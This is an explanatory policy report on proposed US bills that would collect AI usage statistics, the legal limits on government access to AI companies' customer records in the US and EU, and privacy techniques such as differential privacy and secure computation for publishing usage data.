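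### The Workforce Transparency Act

The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), bill S. 4476, would set up a voluntary scheme for AI companies. They could send the Labor Department statistics on the following:

- **Task:** how interactions divide among broad categories such as writing, coding, research and translation.
- **Place:** the same division for each state or metropolitan area.
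- **Age:** the same division for each adult age group.
- **Time:** how use in each category changes.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics would run the scheme with the Census Bureau, publish the combined figures in a database and report to Congress every year. Business customers with negotiated contracts could also take part. For example, a hospital's software company might submit its own figures even if the company hosting its AI model did not.

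Companies could not submit personal data, figures about a particular employer, or anything their contracts keep confidential. The department could not attribute published figures to a company, and the public could not obtain the submissions through a freedom of information request. A federal agency could not draw an "adverse inference" from a company's refusal to take part, for instance by assuming that the company had something to hide. The bill's only penalty is for knowingly misrepresenting data, which the department could ask a court to stop.

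As in the more successful precedents, companies would aggregate the data before sending them, and the public would know about the scheme from the beginning. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026 Section-by-section* (2026), envisages that companies would continue to submit data "on a regular cadence", but the bill does not oblige them to, a weakness it shares with the ADP arrangement.

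Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the bill, as do the Business Software Alliance, the policy group SeedAI and the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, according to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd, Warner Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Collect Data on AI’s Impact* (2026). The companies' support matters because a voluntary scheme would fail without the largest hosts. Supporting the bill requires little of them, since OpenAI and Anthropic already publish similar statistics and every company can choose what to send. Another supporter, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, called transparency essential but added that "we cannot stop there".

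Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced the bill on 30 April 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

### What the Act's figures could and could not show

The main benefit would be a common set of categories, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's studies lack. If both companies used the department's definitions, an official could see whether people in Ohio used AI for different work than people in Texas, or whether its use for coding was growing fastest among workers in their twenties. Such figures could help a state decide which training courses to review.

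The bill asks for the "distribution" of interactions, which could mean only percentages. If every kind of AI use doubled, the percentages would stay the same. The department would also need to know each company's volume to combine the figures correctly. Suppose coding makes up 20% of interactions at company A and 60% at company B. A simple average gives 40%, but if A handles nine tenths of all interactions, the true share is:

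(0.9 × 20%) + (0.1 × 60%) = 24%

The bill's list is not exhaustive, so companies could add their totals, and the department could encourage this in its guidance. Without totals, the database would show what people use AI for but not how much they use it.

The list also leaves out industry. A summary of a patient's note would probably count as writing, along with advertisements and school essays. The index that Brookings proposed would divide use by industry, which would be more helpful to an official trying to learn how much hospitals depend on AI.

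Users' age and location would be easier to report for consumer chatbots than for an API, where the host may know only which software company holds the account.

#### The 91-day rule

Companies could submit only data that were at least 91 days old. If a company reported every quarter, it could not send its figures for January to March until 30 June, when the data from 1 January would be 180 days old. The department would then need time to combine the submissions. By comparison, the Census Bureau took 18 days to publish its AI survey results for the two weeks ending 4 October.

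When announcing the bill, Budd said policymakers needed "real-time data". The delay would make the figures less commercially sensitive, because a competitor would learn about a surge in demand months late. The delay matters little for a review of school courses, but officials who wanted to help workers during a sudden wave of layoffs would need another source of data. The first submission could include two years of older data, which would at least give economists a baseline quickly.

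#### Confidential contracts

The bill excludes anything that a company has promised a customer it will keep confidential, even in aggregate. Large employers are the most likely to negotiate such promises, so the figures would probably understate the share of AI use that is for work. Similarly, Anthropic's studies probably undercount sectors whose customers don't let the company retain their data.

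Companies could reduce this bias by writing contracts that permit aggregated statistics. The bill gives them no reason to do so, and a host that wanted to withhold data could write stricter contracts. The department should at least ask participants what share of their interactions they left out. If their contracts allowed them to reveal that share, the department could warn readers about the gap or adjust for it.

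Officials could learn little about jobs even from complete figures on AI use. If coding requests rose in Austin while its software companies cut staff, they could not tell from the database whether those companies were making the requests. They also could not tell whether AI had replaced the workers or the remaining staff were using it to cope with extra work. The bill would create a working group to improve official data on age and occupation, and officials might learn more about young workers' prospects from those data than from companies' submissions.

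### Bills that ask employers about jobs

Two other bills in Congress would collect information about employment. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which Senator Jim Banks introduced in December 2025, would add questions about AI to federal surveys, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). The bill would also have the Labor Department track how workers move between jobs that AI affects. Companies could volunteer data on their use of AI, but employers would have to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff.

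The bill would also require an AI Workforce Research Hub at the department. The department was already close to launching its own hub when Warner and Budd introduced the bill, according to FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts*. A law would make it harder for a later administration to close the hub.

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, from Warner and the Republican Josh Hawley, relies more on mandatory reporting. MeriTalk reports that federal agencies and large companies would have to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they had left unfilled. The department could later extend the requirement to some smaller companies.

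| | Workforce Transparency Act | AI Workforce PREPARE Act | AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies data | AI companies and their business customers | Survey respondents and employers | Large companies and federal agencies |
| Main subject | Use of AI by task, place and age | Changes in tasks, skills and jobs | Layoffs, hiring, unfilled posts and retraining |
| Compulsory? | No | Only the disclosure about mass layoffs | Yes |
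| Main gap | No data on employment | Little detail on how much AI firms use | Relies on employers to say what AI caused |

Unlike the two voluntary schemes, a compulsory report would cover companies that prefer to say nothing. But companies would still have to decide which job losses AI caused. Suppose an insurer introduces AI to process claims, loses a tenth of its customers in the same year, and cuts 200 of its 1,000 clerks. It could attribute all 200 cuts to AI, or only 100 if it argues that it would have cut the other 100 anyway after losing those customers. It might choose the higher number to impress investors or the lower one to avoid bad publicity.

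Layoffs may also be the wrong thing to count. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, said that the evidence on young workers in the most exposed fields fitted slower hiring better than layoffs, and that some of the slowdown may have begun before the main generative AI models came out. An employer that didn't replace departing staff would not trigger a mass-layoff report. The Warner–Hawley bill's count of unfilled positions could capture this, though employers may find a decision not to hire even harder to explain than a dismissal.

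States may act first. New York's legislature has passed the AI Labor Information Act, which would require private employers to report how AI affects their workforce. In August, supporters were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

Palagashvili suggested that statisticians link firms' answers in business surveys to the firms' actual hiring and wages, which would avoid asking employers about causes. American agencies are starting to share more company records with each other. The Census Project's *FRN on Census Bureau Data Sharing with BEA* (2026) reports that the Census Bureau plans to give the Bureau of Economic Analysis company-level data from its voluntary surveys, so that the two agencies can compare their records on the same company.

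With a link to payroll records, economists could see whether insurers that adopted AI in 2026 hired fewer clerks in 2027 than similar insurers that did not. Adopters might differ in other ways, such as by already growing faster, so economists would need to compare hiring before and after adoption. They would also need to know how heavily each firm used AI, which a yes-or-no survey question can't measure. A model host's records could show this, but S. 4476 would forbid the host to submit figures for a particular employer.

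## Legal limits on government access to customer records

Officials who want records about a particular company or person, rather than totals, have to satisfy privacy law. In the United States, the main constitutional limit is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Officials usually need a warrant for a search, and a judge may issue one only if there is a "fair probability" of finding evidence of a crime. Whether they need a warrant for records held by a bank, a cloud company or a model host therefore depends largely on whether obtaining those records counts as a search.

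### Records that customers have shared with a company

Federal agents who suspected Mitch Miller of making untaxed whiskey subpoenaed copies of his cheques and deposit slips from two banks, without a warrant. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Miller had no reasonable expectation of privacy in these records, because a customer who reveals information to a bank takes the risk that the bank will pass it on. Taken literally, this principle, known as the third-party doctrine, would leave card payments, cloud bills and API logs without constitutional protection, because companies hold all of them.

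Congress restored some protection in 1978 with the Right to Financial Privacy Act, which requires federal agencies to follow a formal procedure to get bank records. The Act covers individuals and partnerships of up to five people, but not corporations. Bank records of a nurse's payments for a personal AI subscription therefore have more protection than records of a hospital's payments to a software company.

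The Supreme Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records from wireless carriers, using a court order that required less evidence than a warrant. The Court held that obtaining seven days or more of such records is a search. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) explains that the Court considered the records unusually revealing and thought that people who carry a phone don't voluntarily share their location in any ordinary sense.

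The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia. The police had no suspect, so they got a "geofence" warrant ordering Google to supply anonymised data on every phone within 150 metres during the hour around the robbery. After the officers narrowed the list, Google gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

The government argued that obtaining just two hours of location data didn't count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on an optional Google service. On 29 June 2026 the Court rejected both arguments, six to three. Its rejection of the second argument matters more for AI, because using a chatbot is also optional. The majority reasoned that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires opting in to something, and that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things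 cell-phone users do". Justice Alito argued in dissent that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect documents held by third parties.

The majority also compared location records to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. Chatbot conversations seem at least as similar to these as location records are. But the ACLU of Massachusetts points out that the comparison does not bind lower courts, because the case was not about emails. William Fallon, a lawyer, notes that Pennsylvania's highest court had already ruled that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their Google searches. Prosecutors could argue that asking a chatbot a question is equivalent to running a search.

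*Chatrie* did not overrule *Miller*, so payment records and cloud bills probably still lack constitutional protection. The privacy blog TeachPrivacy argues that the line between the two cases is hard to justify because bank accounts are as indispensable to daily life as phones. API log metadata could fall on either side of that line. A single entry listing an account, a time and a token count resembles a phone bill, but a year of entries might show that somebody consulted a drug database every night.

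### Warrants that begin with a prompt

The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant in *Chatrie* was valid. That decision will affect "reverse" warrants, which let police search many people's records to find an unknown suspect.

At least one AI company has already received such a warrant. In 2025, federal agents investigating child exploitation knew a suspect only by an online username. The suspect had told an undercover agent about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The agents obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify the user who had asked this around mid-April.

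That prompt was unusual enough to point to one person. A warrant for everyone who had asked how to make a pipe bomb would also cover novelists and worried parents. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, warns that once Google began to comply with geofence warrants, they grew to more than a quarter of the American warrants it received. Google later moved location histories onto users' phones, and now says it can't answer such warrants.

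### What companies can refuse on their own behalf

A company may have rights over its records even when its customers have none. Los Angeles required hotels to keep records of their guests and show those records to any police officer who asked, and made it a crime to refuse. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement to show the records because hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker before they had to comply. The city could still require hotels to keep the records, and could demand them with a subpoena that the hotel could challenge.

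New York City tried to collect similar records in bulk to find illegal short lets. It passed a law in 2018 that would have required Airbnb and other platforms to report every short-term rental each month, including the host's name, address, phone number and income from the rental, whether or not anybody suspected the host. A federal judge blocked the law shortly before it was due to take effect (Engelmayer, 2019, *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of N.Y.*).

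Courthouse News reports that the law would have made Airbnb hand over nearly its whole database on more than 700,000 bookings in 2016. The judge compared this to sending every platform the same subpoena every month forever, according to SDNY Blog's *Judge Engelmayer Enjoins on Fourth Amendment Grounds City Law Requiring Homesharing Platforms*. As in *Patel*, platforms had no neutral forum in which to object before the deadline (Van Voris, 2019, *Airbnb Wins Preliminary Ruling Blocking NYC Demand for Data*). The penalties would have made it hard to refuse, since under the city's first reading of the law, a fine of $1,500 for each of 700,000 bookings would have come to $1.05 billion.

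The city replied that Airbnb had no privacy interest in its customers' data, but Engelmayer found that it had an interest both in keeping the data from competitors and in keeping customers' trust. Model hosts and compute providers have the same interests, so a law requiring them to send the government a monthly copy of every account would probably face the same objections. The ruling was preliminary and came from a trial court, so other judges don't have to follow it.

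### What companies may not volunteer

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 often prohibits companies from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, even though the Fourth Amendment does not. Section 2702 of the Act, as published by FindLaw, covers companies that offer communication or remote computing services to the public. They may not knowingly give any governmental entity a record about a customer, or give anyone the contents of stored communications. The exceptions include the customer's consent, reports of child exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and emergencies in which the company believes in good faith that there is a danger of death or serious injury.

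Compute providers fit this description fairly easily, but model hosts are a less certain case. Pfefferkorn argues that they fit too, because courts have for over 20 years treated an exchange between a person's browser and a website as an electronic communication, even though only a computer answers. The federal agents also cited the Act in their warrant to OpenAI, though Pfefferkorn concedes that they may have copied the wording from a standard form. A panel of lawyers described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* also thought the Act probably applied, but acknowledged that its dated definitions could lead a court to disagree.

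In a 2024 murder case involving Snap and Meta, a California appeal court ruled that companies that can use their customers' content for their own business fall outside the Stored Communications Act, according to the opinion published by California Courts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2025) lists an appeal to the state's supreme court as pending. Under the appeal court's reasoning, the Act might not cover a host that trained its models on consumers' chats, but it might still cover one that only processed a hospital's notes.

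If the Act applies, a host must wait for a legal order or find an exception before giving an agency its customer list or users' chats. If it doesn't, the host could hand them over simply to please the government, and customers would have to rely on their contracts and any other privacy laws that covered them.

The emergency exception also affects OpenAI's referrals to the police, which now include some users who never mention a target, method or time. If the Act covers ChatGPT, the company would need to believe that the danger required disclosure "without delay", and a vague threat might not qualify. The Department of Justice's *Sharing Cyberthreat Information Under 18 USC § 2702(a)(3)* (2014) notes that the definition of a governmental entity covers only American bodies. OpenAI could therefore have given Canadian police the name on the Tumbler Ridge account without relying on an emergency,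 but disclosing the chats would have required an exception.

The Act has two gaps. First, it lets a company give customer records, but not contents, to private parties, so an agency can sometimes buy from a data broker what it would need a legal order to get from the company. A U.S. House of Representatives report supported a bill to close this loophole, but the bill died in the Senate in 2024. Second, *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) explains that under some readings of the Act, officials don't need a warrant for content that is more than 180 days old or that the user has already opened. OpenAI's policy is stricter and requires a warrant or its equivalent for all content. xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas and court orders.

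### The European position

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) regulates how companies and most public bodies use personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. Police follow separate but similar rules. Under the principle of purpose limitation, an organisation must collect personal data for a specified purpose and may not later use them for an incompatible one. The GDPR treats later statistical use as compatible if there are safeguards and nobody uses the results or the data to make decisions about a particular person. It is therefore much easier to reuse business data for statistics than to reuse statistical data for enforcement.

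The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied the GDPR to a bulk request in case C-175/20 (2022). Latvia's tax authority wanted to find people who sold cars without declaring the income. It asked an advertising website for details of all cars advertised over about seven weeks, including the sellers' phone numbers. It also asked for monthly reports after that if it couldn't have direct access.

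The Court allowed such requests if they had a clear legal basis and the authority could show that it needed the data for a specific purpose, could not achieve that purpose with less data, and was collecting them for no longer than strictly necessary. A Latvian court then had to decide whether the authority could have requested only suspicious advertisements instead of all of them. The request resembled New York's, but the European test depends on proving necessity, while the American judge also objected that platforms had no chance to challenge the demand.

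The Court has been stricter about laws that make companies keep data in case the police want them later. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down an EU law that made telecoms companies store details of nearly everyone's calls and messages, though not their contents, for six months to two years. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed general retention for a limited period when a country faces a serious threat to national security that is real and either present or foreseeable. When the purpose is to fight serious crime, retention of this kind of data generally has to be targeted, for example at certain people or places.

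These rulings concern telecoms companies, but they rest on rights to privacy and data protection that apply more widely. A law that ordered every model host to keep all its API logs for two years would probably face the same test. A temporary order that covered particular accounts after a specific threat would have a much better chance of passing.

### Why statistical data stay out of enforcement

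Laws on official statistics are stricter. Title 13 of the US Code lets the Census Bureau use what people and firms report only for statistics, and an employee who discloses it can go to prison for up to five years. Another US law, usually called CIPSEA, protects data that other federal agencies collect under a promise to use them only for statistics, and it rules out regulatory and law enforcement use. EU law has a similar rule for confidential data collected for European statistics.

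The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, once demanded that a paper company hand over its copies of forms it had sent to the Census Bureau. The Supreme Court upheld the demand in 1961 because the law then protected only the forms in the bureau's possession. Congress extended the protection to companies' copies the following year. Investigators can still demand the business records a company used to fill in the form, so a company can't hide evidence by reporting it to the bureau.

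A government would struggle to find a legal basis for a single database of AI usage that served both economists and police. Police could not access records collected under a statistics law. Collecting the records with warrants would require evidence about each account, so the database would contain mainly suspects, whereas economists need records from ordinary customers.

A legislature could pass a new law to collect everything for both statistics and enforcement, but in the United States that law would invite the objections that stopped New York's, and in Europe the government would have to prove that it needed all the data for each purpose. Companies would also have less reason to cooperate. A host could leave a voluntary scheme, and a compute provider in a compulsory one might distort its answers. For example, one common type of chip needs an American export licence once a customer has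 750. If a provider had a Chinese customer with 760, and statisticians shared its answers with export officials, the provider would have a reason to report 740. Economists would no longer have accurate figures, and the data would do little to help export officials because a provider that broke the rules would lie.

In 1942 Congress suspended the Census Bureau's confidentiality rules for the war, and in 1943 the bureau gave the Secret Service information about individual Japanese Americans in Washington, D.C. A later legislature could also remove legal protections for data on AI users, so a promise of confidentiality in law protects people less than not collecting their names.

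### The case for linking them

Supporters of a shared database can point to dangers that no single company would notice. Suppose 40 accounts, spread over several hosts, each ask for one part of a plan to make a pathogen. Each request looks harmless to the host that receives it. A statistical agency with records from every host might see the whole pattern but would have to keep it confidential. If an attack followed, the public would find the agency's silence hard to forgive. Companies could also save money by filing one report instead of two.

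In practice, statistical data would rarely contain such evidence. OpenRouter classifies only about 0.25% of requests, which is enough for statistics. If the 40 accounts each made one suspicious request, a 0.25% sample would contain on average 0.1 of those requests (40 × 0.0025). To catch the group, the agency would need nearly complete logs, which would intrude much more on everybody else's privacy. If a government thinks the danger justifies searching across hosts, it would do better to pass a law for that purpose, with its own safeguards, than to use data collected under a promise of confidentiality.

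If regulators shared data with statistical agencies, but not the reverse, companies would avoid much of the duplicate paperwork. The US tax authority already gives business tax records to the Census Bureau, which doesn't send its survey answers back. An AI regulator could let statisticians use the reports it receives in the same way. It could also check the published statistics and use its own legal powers to investigate unusual figures. However, companies might still slant their reports to the regulator, and the statistics would then contain the same errors.

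### Three requests under these rules

Officials might ask AI companies for monthly totals by sector, a list of large cloud customers, or the text of conversations that a host has flagged as dangerous. The table applies if the Stored Communications Act covers the company.

| Request | Can an American company volunteer it? | What American officials would need to compel it | Main condition in the EU |
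|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly sector totals | Probably, if no total reveals a particular customer | A law that lets companies object | Safeguards while the host compiles the totals |
| List of large cloud customers | Only with each customer's consent | A subpoena for names, or a narrow reporting law | Proof of necessity where the list identifies people |
| Text of flagged conversations | In an emergency and a few other cases | A warrant, in most cases | Strict necessity and normally independent approval |

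The Department of Justice believes that companies may volunteer totals because the Act protects records about "a" subscriber or customer, not about customers in general. On this reading, a company can report a surge in traffic across its network, but not the traffic at one customer's fixed internet address. Some other privacy laws expressly exempt totals and this one doesn't, which could mean that Congress wanted to protect them here. The department rejected that argument, but its opinion doesn't bind a court. A law on AI statistics should therefore expressly exempt totals.

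Some totals would still reveal a customer's usage. If one hospital group used 95% of the health care tokens in a small state, the state's health care total would closely match that group's usage. The host would have to combine the state with others or leave the figure out.

A list of cloud customers consists of names, so aggregating the data can't hide who they are. Many of these customers might consent to disclosure if a provider made it a condition of renting thousands of chips, although those with something to hide would go elsewhere. New York's law tried a version of this by treating continued use of a platform as consent, and the platforms objected to having to deliver that message. A law would be much narrower than New York's if it required one report on each customer above a high threshold, stated why the report was needed and let the provider object before complying. Recent American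 export rules avoid part of the problem by making companies name certain customers when they apply for a licence. The EU's GDPR protects people, not companies, so a list of company names raises few difficulties, but collecting the owners' home addresses and identity numbers would need justification.

Flagged conversations have the most protection because they are content. In the earlier example of a billion chats, only about one automated flag in 11,000 was correct, which is far below a fair probability that a flagged chat contains evidence. After two human reviews, 42% of the remaining cases were dangerous. American courts don't set a percentage, but a judge could much more easily approve a warrant for one of these cases, especially if the investigator described the account's other records.

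A law ordering hosts to scan every chat and forward what they flag would also raise a Fourth Amendment problem. The amendment doesn't restrict a company that searches its own systems for its own reasons, but it can apply when the company searches on the government's orders. This helps explain why American law requires companies to report the child sexual abuse material they find without requiring them to look for it. A government that wants more reports of planned violence could copy that arrangement, but hosts might then monitor less.

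## Technical safeguards: statistics without exposing individual records

A statistical agency can obey every confidentiality law and still publish figures that expose a customer. Suppose a model host removes all names from its records and publishes two totals for the same month.

| Group | Tokens |
|---|---|
| All hospitals in the state | 2,400 million |
| Hospitals in the state outside the capital | 1,650 million |

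Each total covers dozens of hospitals. But if the capital has only one hospital, anyone can subtract the second total from the first and find that this hospital used 750 million tokens.

Percentages can reveal small counts in the same way. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of a group of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the company withholds the figure for high frustration because it is too small, a reader can work out that one conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it helps reveal something about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

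### Minimum group sizes

The simplest safeguard is for the publisher to remove any figure based on fewer than a set number of accounts. The publisher then checks whether readers could work out a removed figure by subtraction, and removes other figures until they can't. In the hospital example, it would have to withhold the total for hospitals outside the capital, even though that total covers dozens of hospitals.

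The EU's rules on data centres allow an average only for groups of at least three sites. If a group had two sites, each operator could work out the other's figure from the average and its own. With three, two operators would have to cooperate to work out the third's. A minimum group size doesn't help when one customer accounts for nearly all of a total, so a publisher also needs a limit on any single customer's share.

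Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), Anthropic's system for turning chats into statistics, reports a group of chats only if it meets minimum numbers of accounts and conversations. Before releasing results from its 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users. They identified nobody, but they linked one group of chats to a popular open-source project because the group's published description had kept some of the software's distinctive wording. Anthropic now plans to raise its minimums substantially, which will also remove more of the uncommon uses from its statistics.

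In tests on a local copy of the system with artificial medical chats, *CLIOPATRA* showed that an attacker who plants conversations can sometimes defeat both minimum group sizes and the removal of private details. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward, partly because the company reveals the sampling dates only after a study. A government that published AI statistics every month would lose that protection because everyone would know when the sampling took place.

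### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a published result can reveal about any one account, whatever else the reader knows. The publisher achieves this by adding random noise. The definition compares two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one of them lacks a single account's records. A procedure M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E:

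Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values giving more privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure, which the simplest methods set to zero. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, including an account in the data can make any result at most e (about 2.7) times as likely. If a competitor thought there was a 50% chance that a particular hospital was in the data, the published result could raise that to at most 73%.

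The standard method for a total is the Laplace mechanism.

1. The publisher chooses a cap, C, and counts no more than C tokens from any account.
2. It adds up the capped figures.
3. It draws a random number z from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and equal tails on both sides. The probability density is e^(−|z|/b) ÷ 2b, where b = C ÷ ε.
4. It adds that number to the total and publishes the result.

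Removing one account changes the capped total by at most C. Shifting the Laplace distribution by C changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(C/b), which equals e^ε, so the method meets the definition.

The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × C ÷ ε. If a host caps each account at one million tokens a week (C) and sets ε to 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4 million tokens. That is 0.07% of a weekly total of two billion tokens, but 28% of a total of five million. Differential privacy therefore suits large groups much better than small ones.

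Each further release weakens the privacy guarantee. Two results with ε = 1 have a combined ε of 2, because a reader can compare them. If the host limits its total ε to 1 for the year and publishes every week, each release gets an ε of 1/52. The noise is then 52 times larger, at about 74 million tokens, which is 3.7% of the two-billion-token total and nearly 15 times the five-million-token total. The host could keep the original accuracy by using ε = 1 every week, but the total for the year would be 52, and the guarantee would mean almost nothing.

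Releasing statistics less often avoids much of this loss. In the table, the yearly budget stays at 1 and the cap grows with the length of the period.

| Schedule | Cap per account | ε per release | Noise (standard deviation) | Total tokens | Noise as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 1 million | 1/52 | 74 million | 2 billion | 3.7% |
| Quarterly | 13 million | 1/4 | 74 million | 26 billion | 0.28% |
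| Yearly | 52 million | 1 | 74 million | 104 billion | 0.07% |

The noise stays the same size as the total grows. If an official compared two weekly figures, the noise in both would combine to a standard deviation of about 5.2% of the total. A jump of 37%, such as the one Ramp measured over four weeks in the autumn, would be obvious, but a rise of 3% would not. The host could reduce the standard deviation of the noise in each weekly figure from 3.7% to about 1.5% of the total by using bell-shaped noise and accepting a δ of one in a million.

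The cap also undercounts large accounts. The software company that serves 300 hospitals in the earlier example uses 4.2 billion tokens a week, but its account would count for only one million. If the host raised the cap to 4.2 billion to count the account in full, even a single release with ε = 1 would have noise of 5.9 billion tokens. Differential privacy can therefore work well for millions of people who each use a chatbot a little, but poorly for business use, where a few accounts may supply most of the volume. The host could protect each note instead of each account. The noise would then be tiny, but readers might work out how much the software company used.

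NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the Census Bureau and large technology companies have used differential privacy successfully, but that a lack of standards makes it harder to adopt. A vendor might claim, for example, that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) offers a common way to judge such claims. An agency should at least ask for the value of epsilon, the number of releases it covers, and whether the guarantee protects a whole account or a single conversation.

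### Applying it to chatbot conversations

Noise is harder to add to a written summary than to a number. *Urania*, a Google paper (Liu, Cohen et al., 2025), describes a method for avoiding this problem.

1. As in Clio, a model summarises each conversation, and software converts the summary into an embedding (a list of numbers).
2. A differentially private algorithm places a number of group centres among the embeddings, and each conversation joins the nearest one.
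3. The system adds noise to the size of each group and skips any group that then falls below a minimum.
4. A model chooses up to five keywords for each of a sample of conversations in the group, from a fixed list. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common.
5. A model writes a description of the group from those keywords alone.

The model in the last step has no access to the conversations, so its description can't reveal more about them than the keywords do. Clio, by contrast, relies on models to follow an instruction to leave out private details.

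Liu and colleagues tested the method on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured how many of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio also appeared in Urania's descriptions. The values of ε below include one unit for the group sizes and one for making the keyword list.

| Setting | Total ε | Topics captured |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy protection | No limit | 90.7% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72.3% |
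| Low privacy | 14 | 46.1% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27.1% |
| High privacy | 5 | 7.8% |

The loss is severe, and even the "high privacy" setting has a weak theoretical guarantee. With ε = 5, including a conversation in the data could make a result up to 148 times as likely, and with ε = 17 the factor is 24 million. These are worst-case limits, but Urania leaked less than the simplified Clio when the researchers attacked both.

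Results on other measures of quality were better. When a model compared descriptions of the same conversation, it chose the private one 62–70% of the time, perhaps because keywords made the descriptions more concise. But it gave both kinds an average of less than 1.4 out of 5, so this is weak evidence in Urania's favour. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the loosest setting to 300 at the strictest, and Liu and colleagues could not tell which subjects disappeared. If they were mainly uncommon ones, an official might still learn that people use chatbots for writing but not that some use them to check drug doses.

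Urania also protects each conversation separately, so somebody who had 200 conversations with a chatbot about an illness would have much weaker protection than somebody who had one. Liu and colleagues leave protection for a user's whole history as an open problem.

Google has since used the method on data from real users. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies it to conversations in which people asked Google's Nano Banana model to make or edit images. Google restricts access to users' images especially tightly, so researchers might otherwise be unable to study such data at all.

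Researchers are also trying to reduce the loss of quality, much of which Liu and colleagues blame on the private grouping algorithm. *CALLIOPE* (2026) counts keywords across the conversations instead of using embeddings, and has a model propose topics from the most common ones. *SHIP* (2026) addresses another weakness, which is that most existing methods publish each attribute separately. A labour ministry could learn how much people use AI for coding and how much they use it in Ohio, but not how much they use it for coding in Ohio. The Workforce Transparency Act calls for combined statistics of that kind.

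### Adding up figures that companies keep secret

Several model hosts might agree to publish their combined token count but not want to show their own figures to each other or to the government. Secure computation lets them calculate the total without revealing their individual counts. For example, if three hosts processed 50, 80 and 30 billion tokens for health care customers, the computation would reveal only the total of 160 billion.

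1. Each host splits its figure into three random numbers that add up to it once everyone ignores whole thousands. Host A, for example, splits 50 into 412, 873 and 765, which add up to 2,050.
2. Each host keeps one of its numbers and sends one to each of the others.
3. Each host adds the three numbers it now holds, drops the thousands and publishes the result.
4. Anyone can add the three published results and drop the thousands again.

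| Figure | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's 50 billion | 412 | 873 | 765 |
| B's 80 billion | 231 | 604 | 245 |
| C's 30 billion | 958 | 117 | 955 |
| Published result | 601 | 594 | 965 |

The published results add up to 2,160, so the total is 160 billion. Host A received only 231 and 958, from which it can learn nothing about the other hosts' figures.

This method hides each host's figure, but people may still be able to work it out from the total. If A and B shared their figures, they could subtract their combined 130 billion tokens from the total of 160 billion and learn that C processed 30 billion. The hosts could add noise to the total before publishing it. This gives a more accurate result than having each host add its own noise. If four hosts each independently added noise of 1.4 million tokens, the noise in the total would be 2.8 million,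 twice as much as adding it once.

Secure computation might also help detect customers who split their orders, such as the company that rented 700 chips from each of four cloud providers to stay below the American export threshold. The providers could enter the company's rentals under its registration number and calculate only whether the total exceeded the threshold. They would not have to show each other their customer lists, which should ease concerns about competition law. But a company that used a different subsidiary at each provider would still go undetected unless the providers had traced the subsidiaries to the same owner.

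For more complex calculations, organisations can use a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that keeps data hidden even from whoever operates the machine. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by the non-profit OpenMined, describes a small test between Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic supplied an open-source model as a stand-in for its own, and the institute supplied a biology dataset. They ran the evaluation on Nvidia H100 chips without either side disclosing its material to the other. OpenMined believes this was the first practical test of its kind between two organisations. Combining usage records from several competitors would be harder than evaluating a model in this way, both technically and commercially. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, the American government's AI testing centre has also agreed to research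 private evaluations with OpenMined.

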